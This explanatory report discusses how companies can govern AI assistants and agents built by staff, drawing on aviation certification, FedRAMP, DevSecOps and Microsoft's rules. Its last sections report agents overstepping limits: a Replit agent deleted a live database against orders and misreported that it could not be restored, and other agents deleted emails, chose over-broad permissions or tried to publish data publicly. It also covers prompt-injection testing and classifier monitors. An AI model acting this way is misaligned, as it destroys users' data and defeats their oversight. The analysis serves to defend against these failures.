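The reported hours are hard to believe. If 28 people spent 1,258 hours on a seven-month project, each worked only about 45 hours. Umer also lists 22 tasks for a single requirement, which would average 46 minutes each. The figures come from the firm's own time-tracking system, and they probably leave out much of the work or count people who were mostly busy elsewhere. Nobody outside the firm can check, because its name and the project details are confidential.

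The shorter times to find and fix defects are more convincing, because they don't depend on how the team divided the requirements. They are also easy to explain, since a team that tests every month will usually find a mistake sooner than one that tests at the end. But the comparison covers only two projects, which had different functions, and the Scrum team had a pilot, a safety engineer and an outside Scrum expert that the other team lacked.

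The team members were positive about Scrum, but 70% said it made them repeat verification work in every sprint, and 90% wanted more automation. This repetition matters for AI assistants too, because frequent small changes are practical only if each round of testing takes little work.

The certification authority agreed to let the firm use Scrum and to hold the second and third audits after about half of the sprints. It also watched more closely, with four visits for this project, whereas the firm's earlier projects had typically needed three document reviews and one visit. Umer writes that the firm delivered the software "in a certifiable state", which is a weaker claim than saying the authority approved it.

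### Agile teams and the EU AI Act

Agile teams that build AI systems now have a similar problem, because the EU AI Act requires risk management, documentation and human oversight but does not explain how to fit them into a sprint. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 113 articles of the Act and turned those that require a team to do something into 12 short guidelines. Each guideline is tied to a meeting or document that agile teams already have. For example, a team assigns responsibility for AI in its working agreement, reviews AI outputs at the end of each sprint, and includes data checks in its definition of done.

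Eleven practitioners rated the guidelines from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and feasibility, and then gave interviews averaging about half an hour. Most median ratings were 4. Regular human review of AI outputs scored 5 on all three measures. Documenting how AI had influenced a piece of work scored 3 for feasibility, and one participant strongly disagreed that it was feasible. Several participants said the guidelines would work only if they became part of existing routines.

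These are opinions about the guidelines, not results from using them. Schrader and colleagues recruited most participants through their own professional networks and did not test whether a team that follows the guidelines would comply with the law. The group of guidelines on sandboxes also needs care, because the Act's regulatory sandboxes are schemes run by national authorities. A team does not enter one just by trying out a system in a separate test environment.

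Schrader and colleagues say the main duties on high-risk systems start in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Two participants distinguished between developing AI and developing with AI, and thought documenting sandbox tests made sense only for the first. Most everyday use is closer to developing with AI. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot has no sprint review or definition of done to attach a guideline to, and recording AI's influence on every email would take more effort than it is worth.

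### What everyday AI use can borrow

The most useful idea is to base the amount of evidence on the consequences of failure. DO-178C and IEC 62304 both do this, and neither relaxes its requirements for software that is short or quick to write.

Level E is a good model for a self-service tier. It has no objectives, but the developer still has to justify placing the software there. An employee could similarly write one sentence explaining why a wrong answer would do little harm. This takes a minute and gives a reviewer something to check later.

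IEC 62304's allowance for outside protection also applies well to AI assistants, because an assistant with fewer permissions needs less evidence about its model. DO-178C's related category of user-modifiable software is the closest match in either standard to an employee building an assistant on a company platform. Users may change this software within set limits without a regulator's review, but the maker must first show that the changes cannot interfere with the rest of the system.

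A company can also collect evidence as changes happen. Whenever the owner of the boiler assistant edits its instructions, the platform could save the old and new versions, the model's name, the date and the test results. This has to happen automatically because a facilities manager, unlike Umer's firm, has no separate team to write the documents.

Traceability could be as simple as a short table. For the boiler assistant, it might look like this:

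| Requirement | What implements it | How the company checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers come from the manuals | An instruction and the search tool | 15 questions with known answers |
| The assistant admits when it doesn't know | An instruction | Five questions the manuals don't answer |
| It ignores orders hidden in documents | An instruction and the model's training | Three documents with planted orders |
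| It cannot send or change anything | The platform's permissions | A check of the settings |

If the owner removes the second instruction, the table shows which test is now most likely to fail. But the links in the first three rows are much weaker than in aviation. An engineer can often show that a change to one part of an autopilot doesn't affect another part. With a language model, a new sentence about the tone of the answers might also make the assistant more likely to guess. The company therefore has to run all the tests after any edit, which is practical because there are only 23. Only the link in the last row works as it does in aviation, because permissions are ordinary software settings.

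### What does not carry over

The aviation methods rely on specialists whom most users don't have. Umer's 28 team members included testers, certification specialists and a pilot, and their firm had worked on flight control software for two decades. Even the doubtful figure of 17 hours per requirement is nearly three times the six hours that the hypothetical firm described earlier needs for a full review. A company could use the complete method for a few dangerous AI uses, but not for 400 new ones a week.

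Requirements are also less stable in everyday AI use. Agile teams accept changes, but they write down what the software must do before they build each part. Umer's project had only five requirement changes in seven months. Someone using a chatbot often finds out what they want by trying different prompts, and may change the purpose several times in an afternoon. It makes little sense to collect evidence before the use has settled. A company could start keeping records when someone saves an assistant, shares it or gives it access to a tool.

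Test results are harder to reproduce with a language model. An autopilot function given the same inputs in the same state should produce the same result, so one pass is strong evidence for that case. A language model may give different results, so the boiler assistant's tests have to be run three times. Language models are also harder to test thoroughly. Four tests were enough to check how three conditions in the autopilot affected one decision, but nobody can list the conditions that lead a language model to a particular answer. Passing the test questions therefore shows much less than passing the tests for Level A.

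The last difference is that aviation has an independent certifier. An aircraft maker must convince an authority before it can sell its product. When a method is unfamiliar, the authority may ask for more evidence or, as in Umer's case, visit more often. Aviation authorities delegate some of this work to people inside companies, but they supervise those people. An employee's assistant works just as well without any records, so its owner has little reason to keep accurate test results unless someone else reads them and can switch the assistant off.

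## Automating checks each time something changes: DevSecOps

If software runs an assistant's tests after every edit and blocks any version that fails, the owner can't neglect the tests. Software companies call this DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations, because they run security checks while they build and run a program instead of at the end. The automatic steps between an edit and the version people use are called a pipeline.

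In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) describe the idea behind DevSecOps as a "shift left", which means tackling problems early in development. They wanted the makers of the most advanced AI models to adopt it, but found that existing descriptions of AI development gave little detail on what to do at each stage. A staff-built assistant is much simpler than a new model, so the stages of its development are easier to write down.

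### One change, from edit to rollback

Suppose the facilities manager wants her boiler assistant to give every pressure in bar, and adds a sentence to its instructions. When she saves the change, the platform stores a new version alongside the old one, with her name and the time. Programmers call this a commit. Her colleagues still use the old version.

The platform then runs the assistant's 23 tests three times each. It also scans the new version for passwords pasted into the instructions and checks any added software against lists of known security flaws.

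The next check uses policy as code, which means writing rules so that a computer can test whether a system complies and block it if it doesn't. A program compares the assistant's settings, such as its folders, tools and permitted users, with the company's rules. The new sentence changes none of these settings, so the version passes.

In a staged release, five of the assistant's 50 users get the new version first. The platform monitors how often it fails, how often it cannot answer and how many people complain, and compares these figures with the old version's. If the five users together ask 20 questions a day, a fault that affects one answer in 100 has only an 18% chance of appearing on the first day, so the stage has to last longer than a day.

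If the new version does worse, the platform restores the old one, which is called a rollback. A rollback takes seconds, but it cannot recall an email or correct a boiler that someone has already set to the wrong pressure. It therefore works best for assistants that only answer questions, which are usually less dangerous.

A new model version should trigger the same tests as an edit by the owner. Since suppliers don't always announce updates, the platform could also run the tests every night.

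This would save the invented firm much of the 130 hours that a model update would otherwise take, because people would check only the failures. Some of those will be false alarms, since a sound assistant with a 98% chance of passing each run has a 94% chance of passing all three. About 31 of the firm's 520 assistants would therefore fail by chance. Checking those at 15 minutes each would take around eight hours, plus the time spent on real faults.

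### A rule that a computer can apply

Suppose the company does not want any staff-built assistant to read personal data and also send messages outside the firm. The rule might look like this:

```
when someone tries to release an assistant:
    if "reads personal data" is unknown
       or "can send outside the firm" is unknown:
        block the release and ask a reviewer
    else if it reads personal data
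       and it can send outside the firm:
        block the release and tell the owner why
    else:
        go on to the next rule
```

In the first case, the facilities manager lets the boiler assistant email a heating contractor. The assistant still reads only manuals, so the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. It passes this rule, but another rule blocks it because its advance approval does not cover tools that send anything.

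In the second case, she also connects it to tenants' repair requests, which contain names and phone numbers. Both answers are now yes, so the platform blocks the release. She can disconnect the repair requests, remove the email tool or ask a reviewer for an exception.

The rule depends on accurate labels. If someone saves a list of tenants' phone numbers in the folder of manuals, the platform still records that the assistant reads no personal data. A scan for phone numbers would catch that list but would probably miss a paragraph about a tenant's illness.

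Two assistants can also do together what the rule forbids either to do alone. For example, one reads the repair requests and writes a summary to a shared folder, and the other reads that folder and emails the contractor. Both pass the check unless the platform labels the summary as personal data because it came from the repair requests.

Someone therefore has to test the rule itself. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), a set of US government requirements for cloud services, requires a provider that says a firewall blocks certain traffic to show that the firewall rule is in place and, separately, that the traffic is being blocked. A company could test its personal data rule the same way, by trying every week to release a dummy assistant that violates it. If the release succeeds, the rule has stopped working.

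### Authorisation based on continuing evidence

US government departments apply the same thinking to whole systems. Before a federal system can run, a senior official must accept the risk and grant an authorisation to operate. At the Defense Department, this authorisation traditionally lasted up to three years, during which the software might change hundreds of times.

In February 2022 the department set conditions for a continuous authorisation to operate, which remains valid as long as the evidence stays good. To qualify, a team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software through an approved DevSecOps design. In September 2025 the department announced a new framework for managing cyber risk, whose main principles include automation and continuous monitoring.

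The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the civilian counterpart, vets cloud services for government use and publishes more about its results. In March 2025 it announced a new vetting route called 20x. FedRAMP argues that making engineers wait for a separate group to audit their changes is too slow and expensive.

Under the older route, known as Rev5, providers described their security in long documents. Under 20x they have to show that they achieve a list of outcomes. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include several that would suit a platform for AI assistants:

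- The provider logs and monitors every modification.
- Where reasonable, it makes changes by releasing a new recorded version instead of altering the running system.
- It automates the testing of changes throughout deployment.
- It can generate an up-to-date inventory automatically.
- Each user or device can reach only the resources it needs.

How often the provider has to check depends on the kind of evidence. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, written when 20x still used the older security levels, required checks on machines at least every three or seven days, depending on the level. Checks on anything else, such as staff training, were due every three months. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, providers in the second pilot had to automate the checks for at least 70% of the indicators.

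In practice, continuous authorisation still includes a yearly review of whether its frequent automatic checks are meaningful. Certifications run from Class A, the entry level, to Class D, the most demanding. Providers in Classes B to D need an independent assessment of every indicator at least once a year, and the assessors must examine the actual security measures, including the code where appropriate, rather than rely on documents or screenshots. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) add a readable report to customers every three months.

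FedRAMP is also giving up advance approval of individual changes. Under the older route, a provider had to request permission for a significant change, and the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that approval took four to 12 months. FedRAMP (2025) describes a replacement, optional for providers on the older route, in which the provider notifies its customers of the change. The replacement gives providers more freedom than the medical device plans discussed earlier, which list the permitted changes beforehand.

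Customers still have to act on what they receive. In June 2026 the audit office GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

### How far FedRAMP 20x has got, and how fast it is

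The AI company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification under FedRAMP 20x. Class C roughly corresponds to the old "moderate" level, the most common on FedRAMP's list. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by 3 November there were also seven Class A certifications, but none in Class B or D. Several services, including ChatGPT, held certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 products had started the process.

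Class D, the most demanding class, is further behind. In July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot it in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027, and it published proposed requirements for a pilot in October. Under FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027.

Several waiting times can be calculated from dates FedRAMP has published, but they measure different things. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* gives the figures for the first pilot, a similar FedRAMP account (2026) gives those for the second, and EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) gives the Class C listing date.

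| Route | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rev5, late 2024 | Over a year, at times nearly two | Final authorisation |
| Rev5, September 2025 | Under 30 days | FedRAMP's final review |
| 20x, first pilot | About two months | Opening of submissions to first approvals |
| 20x, second pilot | 108 days | Start of the pilot to first approvals |
| 20x, Class C | 58 days | Opening of the route to the date on the first listing |

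The largest improvement, from more than a year to under 30 days, came on the old document-based route, after FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and stopped trying to eliminate every risk in the final review. The 20x figures show when the first applicants succeeded, so they are a poor guide to the typical wait. Automated evidence still had to wait for people to read it. In the first 20x pilot, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and finished reviewing only 13 before the phase ended.

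In the second pilot, reviews went much faster when the provider explained the purpose of each piece of evidence, defined what would count as a failure, and had an assessor review the code that ran the checks. Assessors were still unsure how deeply to test.

FedRAMP also learned that providers would have to involve their engineering teams heavily. To get this kind of evidence for staff-built assistants, a company has to build the pipeline once, on a shared platform, for every assistant to use.

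### Whether outside approval makes changes safer

A pipeline automates some decisions that a manager or committee used to make. The best-known evidence on whether those human decisions helped comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who build and run software. For its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, DORA asked how organisations approved changes and how well they delivered software, measured by how often they released, how long a change took to reach users, how fast they recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed.

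DORA found that respondents who needed formal approval from outside their team, such as from a change board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

The first result is weaker than it looks. A board that meets once a week slows releases almost by definition, and faster releases score better on most of the measures. The cause could also run the other way, since a company that has had several bad outages is more likely to set up a board. Banks may have strict approval and old, fragile software for unrelated reasons. The second result matters more for risk review, but respondents estimated their own failure rates, and such a survey could easily miss a modest benefit.

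The survey respondents were also mostly professionals whose colleagues could read their code. DORA recommended replacing outside approval with automated tests and review by those colleagues. That doesn't support letting an accountant release an agent that nobody else has looked at.

AI now writes much more of the code than it did in 2019. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It concludes that AI mainly amplifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones. The report links heavier use of AI to faster delivery, but also to less stable releases.

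DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge, and that the report measured them in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average team from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. These results are also correlations, and the amplifier finding doesn't show whether a senior engineer's approval would prevent failures in code written with AI.

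Some companies may be bringing such approval back. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed the account, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code.

Whatever happened at Amazon, a rule that requires sign-off whenever AI helped is hard to keep narrow. Suppose 20 developers each make five AI-assisted changes a day and a senior engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each one. That comes to nearly 17 hours of review a day, about the full working time of two people, who would soon start to skim. It makes more sense to require sign-off for changes that could do serious damage, whether a person or an AI wrote them, and to let the pipeline check the rest.

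### Language models as reviewers

A company could also have a language model do some of the reading. The model can fill in a review form from an assistant's settings, point out missing answers, sort submissions by urgency, or judge whether a use should go ahead. The later a task comes in this list, the more the company depends on the model being right.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, asked Microsoft developers what help they wanted from AI. They emailed 8,000 people in July 2025 and kept 860 valid responses. One topic was quality and risk management, which includes testing, code review, security and compliance. Of the 155 people who wrote substantive answers about it, 44.5% wanted AI to write tests for each change and report what remained untested. Of the 353 who wrote about development, 27.8% wanted a quality check while they were still writing the code.

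In the quality and risk category, developers would not allow any AI system to make a judgement, approve a piece of work or attest to a result. One complained that many of the automated comments on code changes "are just plain wrong". The survey covers one company and measures what people would like, which may differ from what they would use. But a risk reviewer could adopt the design that Choudhuri and colleagues suggest, in which ordinary software runs the exact checks first and a model handles the rest. For example, a program can look up whether an assistant has permission to send email, so that check does not need a language model, which could get it wrong.

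Evidence on the accuracy of automated risk sorting is limited. The two tests described earlier gave mostly good results, but they used short descriptions of AI uses, which are tidier than what employees write in a hurry.

Models can agree on a wrong answer, so close agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Choudhuri and colleagues had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sort the survey answers into themes. The models' average Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.94, far higher than for people classifying AI systems under the EU AI Act. But the tasks were different, and the researchers refined, merged or dropped themes on which the models disagreed too much, which raises the average. Two researchers also checked the themes and a selection of the results, to catch errors the models might share.

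Choudhuri and colleagues chose models from three companies because models from one family share training data and goals, so they can make the same mistakes. A second safety measure adds little if whatever defeats the first also defeats it. Ee and colleagues give an extreme example from 1961, when a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the aircraft's break-up made two more ineffective, and only the last prevented a detonation.

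The invented firm has eight dangerous uses a week, or 416 a year. Suppose a model that screens submissions misses 10% of them, about 42 a year. Adding a second model that also misses 10% would cut that to about four if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but only to about 21 if it missed half of what the first one missed. The firm can find out which figure is closer only by having people review some of the uses that both models passed.

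The model that judges a submission can also repeat the errors of the model that wrote it. For example, an employee might ask the company chatbot to describe a new assistant for the review form. The chatbot might write that a folder called "suppliers" contains only company names, when it also holds the bank details of self-employed workers. The same model could then accept that description when it reviews the form and recommend approval. A different model may help, but it would still be judging from the wrong description. The firm should give the judging model a list of the assistant's actual permissions and a sample of the files, and treat any text from the applicant as a claim to check.

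A model is much safer to introduce if it can refer uses to a person but not approve them. Its false alarms take up reviewers' time, but a dangerous use it misses gets the same scrutiny as before, provided reviewers don't become less careful because the model is there.

### Prompts that pass through no pipeline

A pipeline needs a version to test and a release to hold back. Saved assistants and scheduled automations on a company platform have these, but prompts typed into a chat window don't, because the model answers within seconds of the user sending them.

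The company can send changes to the chatbot's settings, such as its standing instructions, the data it connects to and the tools it can use, through a pipeline of automated checks. These checks would not detect an employee pasting in a colleague's sick note, because that doesn't change a setting. They would also miss assistants that people build on personal accounts.

A pipeline can check only part of what an agent does. Before release, it can establish that the agent can send email and block the agent if that breaks a rule, but it cannot check messages the agent has yet to write. A check on those messages, or on a typed prompt, has to run inside the tool at the moment of use.

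## Building limits into the tools people use

A company can't predict every message an assistant will write, but it can limit the damage that any message or action could do by building restrictions into the platform where staff create and run their assistants. If nothing built there can email customers, reviewers don't have to ask 400 owners whether their assistants might send a bad email. They examine the platform once, and its restrictions apply to every use, including future ones.

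Jennifer Jewer and Nadège Levallet recommend building limits into tools as part of "minimum viable governance", meaning the least oversight that still manages risk effectively. Burnham writes in *Balance AI innovation and risk with ‘minimum viable governance’* that they want platforms to enforce the controls and flag anything unusual, so that reviewers mostly monitor use instead of approving it beforehand. Burnham reports faster decisions and more new opportunities at companies that followed an earlier, related idea, but these benefits don't show whether the companies had fewer accidents.

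### What a platform can limit

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections | Only sources that the company has approved | An approved folder contains a file that doesn't belong there |
| Permissions | The assistant opens only what its user may open | The user may open too much |
| Actions | No more than 20 emails a day | Twenty wrong emails |
| Spending | $20 a month for each assistant | A cheap action does expensive damage |
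| Sharing | Up to ten people | One of the ten relies on a wrong answer |
| Logging | The platform records every prompt, output and action | Nobody reads the log |
| Expiry | The platform deletes the assistant after a year unless its owner renews it | The owner renews it without looking |

Suppose an agent sends payment reminders to a firm's 10,000 customers, and its instructions contain the wrong bank account number. Without a limit, it could email all of them within an hour. If the platform allows 20 emails a day and the owner notices the mistake after three days, at most 60 customers have received the wrong number. The limit reduces the harm even if nobody foresaw the mistake, though it doesn't make the mistake less likely.

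Some agents need to exceed a limit for good reason. For example, the owner of an agent that sends 500 reminders on the first of every month has to ask for a higher limit. Reviewers can then spend their time on these requests, which are far fewer than all the uses on the platform.

### Microsoft's rules for its own staff

Microsoft has published more detail than most companies about how it governs what its staff build. In slides from April 2026, *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026) counted more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents at a company with about 200,000 employees and 105,000 vendor staff. The slides don't separate the two, but Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) put the agents alone in the hundreds of thousands by August. Microsoft counts simple assistants that only answer questions as agents.

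Reviewing all of these agents by hand is impractical. At the invented firm's rate of six hours per review, even 200,000 agents would take 1.2 million hours to review, or a year's work for nearly 700 people. Microsoft's figures don't include reviews, so we can't calculate what share of the agents started without one.

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* (May 2026) describes the company's rules, which depend mainly on the tool a person uses to build the agent. SharePoint, in the first row, is Microsoft's system for shared documents, and a connector is a link to another program or data source.

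| Tool | Open to | What its agents can do | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint agent builder | All staff | Retrieve information from SharePoint | None |
| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | All staff | Retrieve information from company content and websites | None |
| Copilot Studio (full version) | All staff | Read data, change data and complete tasks through connectors | Before wide publication |
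| Foundry and Agent Toolkit | Developers | Automate work across internal and external systems | Before wide publication |

For the first two tools, the IT department relies on controls over the data rather than checking each agent beforehand, though it removes an agent if someone complains. Files and sites carry one of four main labels, from "public" to "highly confidential", and software scans for passwords and other sensitive information that isn't properly protected. Powers and colleagues add that staff can't by themselves give an app access to company data, and that new third-party apps are off by default.

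Microsoft's documents conflict on some rules. The May guide's introduction limits less technical employees to tools that only retrieve information, but its overview opens the full version of Copilot Studio to all roles. The guide also lets people share agents from a personal Copilot Studio environment with up to ten others, while the April slides allow no sharing from personal environments. The rules may have changed between the two documents. A company that copies them will have to resolve these conflicts itself.

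Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy* recommends a similar arrangement to customers. Anyone may build agents in zone 1, but these agents are private and can only read content their makers can already access. In zone 2, IT-approved makers build agents for other teams, and these agents go through an IT-managed review. Zone 3 is for professional developers and the systems the business depends on most.

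Each zone consists of separate environments, in which an administrator decides who can build and which connectors work. A maker who wants a more powerful connector therefore has to move to an environment with stricter rules. An intake form, by contrast, relies on the maker to report that the agent needs the connector.

Powers and colleagues describe four colour-coded risk levels for agents that staff want to publish. Microsoft approves green agents automatically. Yellow agents go live while the review is under way, amber ones wait for approval, and red ones need a special exception. Yellow is a useful compromise if any harm during the review would be easy to undo, but it would be a bad choice for an agent that emails customers.

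Microsoft has a commercial interest in presenting this as a success because it sells most of the tools involved. One of them, Agent 365, keeps the inventory and costs $15 per user per month, so a company with 10,000 users would pay $1.8 million a year. Microsoft hasn't published incident rates or a comparison with companies that use other methods. It also admits that the work is incomplete. The April slides list "partial blind spots" in monitoring, and Redmond Channel Partner reports that the operating model is unfinished. Microsoft's experience shows that a very large company can run such a scheme, but not how much harm the scheme prevents.

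### One assistant, from one user to the whole company

Suppose a Microsoft event planner uses Agent Builder to make an assistant that answers questions about the company's travel rules. It can search documents and reply, but it can't book or change anything. Nobody reviews it. The registry records its details automatically, so Microsoft's administrators can see who built it, who can use it and what data it can access. When she leaves the company, IT deletes it.

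Four teammates want to use the planner's assistant too, so she sends them a link. The assistant works as before, but now it matters whose permissions it uses. If it searches with the planner's access, a teammate could receive an answer from a budget file that only she may open. If it searches with each person's own access, the budget stays private, but two people may get different answers to the same question. Powers and colleagues include this choice in Microsoft's risk assessment. Their rules also require a second owner when someone shares an Agent Builder assistant with embedded content.

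Next, the team wants the assistant to file expense claims. Agent Builder doesn't allow this, so the planner has to rebuild it in Copilot Studio with a connector that can write to the expenses system. Under the zoned guidance, she would now need IT's approval to build the agent, and IT would review it. The May guide would let her publish it to ten people before the full review applies.

The full review begins when she wants to offer the assistant to the whole company through its catalogue. Specialists then examine its security, privacy, accessibility and compliance with Microsoft's responsible AI rules, as well as the environment where she built it. A team must own it and periodically confirm that it still complies. Some countries add further steps. For example, European works councils had to review Microsoft's assistant for personnel and IT questions because it could access sensitive personal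 information.

The number of users is a poor measure of risk, though it is a convenient trigger for review because the platform can count them. The expenses assistant could file wrong claims for its first ten users, and an agent that emails clients for one salesperson might never have a second user. Microsoft says in the May guide that agents that change data or take actions need more review, but its detailed rules list formal reviews only for wide publication. A company could close this gap by also requiring a review the first time an assistant gains a tool that changes something or contacts someone outside the company.

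### Why inheriting the user's permissions is not enough

An assistant with its user's permissions can't do anything the user couldn't do already, but people usually do only a small part of what their permissions allow. An employee might have access to 50,000 files and open 200 of them in a year. If one of the others is a salary list that someone stored in the wrong folder, the employee will probably never find it. An assistant that searches all 50,000 could quote it in reply to a question about staff costs.

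Permissions also don't account for speed. Someone who deletes the wrong emails by hand, one every three seconds, will lose 40 in two minutes, while an agent that deletes ten a second will lose 1,200. Aisha Hasan, a product manager at Microsoft, says staff who build agents with little technical background can more easily do something risky because "AI lets them do it that much faster and easier".

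The agent also lacks the user's sense of what a permission is for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three near-misses inside the company with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In one, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. In another, it couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the third, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software, with further deletions queued that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automated check stopped all three.

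A safer rule is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, even if its user has more. The travel assistant needs to read only one folder, so it should not be able to search the planner's mailbox. But someone has to work out what each task requires, and an agent with too few permissions will keep failing or asking for more. A platform can reduce this work by offering a few ready-made sets of permissions, such as "read one folder" or "draft emails but don't send them".

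### How often people approve what an agent asks

Even a narrow set of permissions may allow actions that are right in one case and wrong in another. Many agents handle this with a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve the next action before the agent takes it. This seems to solve the problem of reviewing each use, because the person who knows the task best does the reviewing.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session this way or turned off prompts for a particular command.

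The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment. In each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that the experiment measured whether they would approve it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

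Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused to approve the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. Some may not have understood it, and others may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. An accountant might do worse with a technical prompt, but perhaps better with a question like "Send this invoice to all customers?"

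Users seem to pay more attention to plans. When Claude Code proposes a plan and asks for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. This gives some support to Reid and colleagues' idea of approving an agent's plan instead of the agent, though a plan may still leave out the step that causes the damage.

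### Asking only when it matters

The alternative is to let the agent carry out routine actions and ask only before those that are irreversible or affect someone outside. Anthropic built a version of this called auto mode and began making it the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. A program called a classifier sorts each action as safe or risky and lets the safe ones go ahead. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to ordinary permission prompts.

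The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A company can add its own prohibitions to these. The classifier also checks where information is going, because saving code to a team's private store is routine, while saving it to a public one could be a leak.

On the dangerous commands from the experiment, the classifier did far better than the testers:

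| | Dangerous commands blocked (of 1,053) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that people blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. Asking a person to approve every command as well would therefore have blocked very few additional commands.

Anthropic's other results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on deliberately hostile actions fell from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety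 research company.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with the checks off, so the test could hardly show how much the classifier helps.

All of these figures are about programming and come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes a sensible division, using auto mode for all his own coding but checking each result himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him.

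An office agent needs a similar division. Suppose it handles 60 complaints, and for each one it reads the message, looks up the order, drafts a reply and sends it. Asking before every action would mean 240 prompts. Asking only before sending a reply would still mean 60, and Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in 20 after fewer prompts than that. The agent could instead show the replies in six groups of ten and ask separately about any refund above €50. The employee would still have to read 60 replies, but could compare those in each group.

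Making an action reversible can remove the need for an agent to ask the employee for approval. If the mail system keeps deleted messages for 30 days, an agent can clear out old newsletters without asking about each one. A ten-minute hold on outgoing messages gives the employee a chance to cancel them. These delays are ordinary software features and don't depend on the model's judgement.

### Two deletions

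In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from the programming company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and the restoration worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate live databases from those used for development.

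Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails, had also clearly told it to suggest which messages to delete and wait for her approval. The agent had followed that instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the software had to shorten its record of the conversation to make room, and it removed the instruction in the process. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

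Both users had told their agents to ask for permission, but neither system enforced the instruction. Instructions influence what a model does but don't make any action impossible. Replit's change after the incident was a real limit, because an agent that can reach only the development database can't delete the live one, regardless of what is in its context. A similar limit for Yue's agent would have been permission to label messages but not delete them.

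Her test also shows why a good record on a small task is weak evidence about a larger one. The inbox changed while the agent kept the same model, tools and permissions, so many reassessment triggers would not have fired. A limit on deletions per hour would have worked in both inboxes.

### Treating a model as a possible insider threat

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a more general argument for such limits in a post on 10 October 2026, summarised in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but they can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or internal numbers. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella concludes that a company should assume any advanced model could be compromised and contain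 it from the start, whatever its supplier promises.

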